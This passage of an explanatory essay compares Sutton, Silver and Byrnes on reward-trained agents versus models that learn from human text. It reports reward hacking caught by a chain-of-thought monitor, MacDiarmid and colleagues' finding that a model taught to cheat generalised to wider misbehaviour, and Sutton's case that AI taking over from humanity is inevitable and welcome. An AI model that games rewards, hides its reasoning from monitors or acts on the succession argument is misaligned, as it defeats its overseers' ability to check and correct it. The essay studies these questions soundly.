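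Text also lets people give instructions without spelling out every exception. A language model asked to improve someone's fitness can work out that a paint shaker doesn't count. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects such failures to return in future agents because programmers write reward functions in code. Silver and Sutton's reward network could itself be a language model that reads the user's goal, but it would then depend on human text and could be fooled like other judges.

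A model is also easier to monitor when it reasons in human language. OpenAI's monitor caught so many reward hacks because the model was reasoning in English. Silver and Sutton's agents might not reason in a human language, since they would be free to find other ways of thinking.

However, human writing contains many examples of lying, flattery and cheating. Imitation also provides no way to notice harm. A model that gives bad medical advice in a good doctor's style never learns that the patient got worse, whereas an agent that tracks the patient's health could.

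MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment supports both sides, because learning from human text may have helped misbehaviour spread, but it also enabled the researchers to limit it with a sentence or two. After the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

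### Sutton on succession

Sutton and Byrnes also want somewhat different things. In his interview with Patel, Sutton argued that AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably take over from humanity as it is now. His reasons were that no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He encourages people to feel positive about this and thinks they can choose to see AIs as their offspring.

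Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He did say that change should be voluntary.

Byrnes objects that Sutton overlooks the option of building AI that is far more capable than people and still cares about them, much as working adults look after pets and elderly parents who contribute nothing to the economy. Silver seems closer to this view than Sutton does. Byrnes quotes Silver as saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
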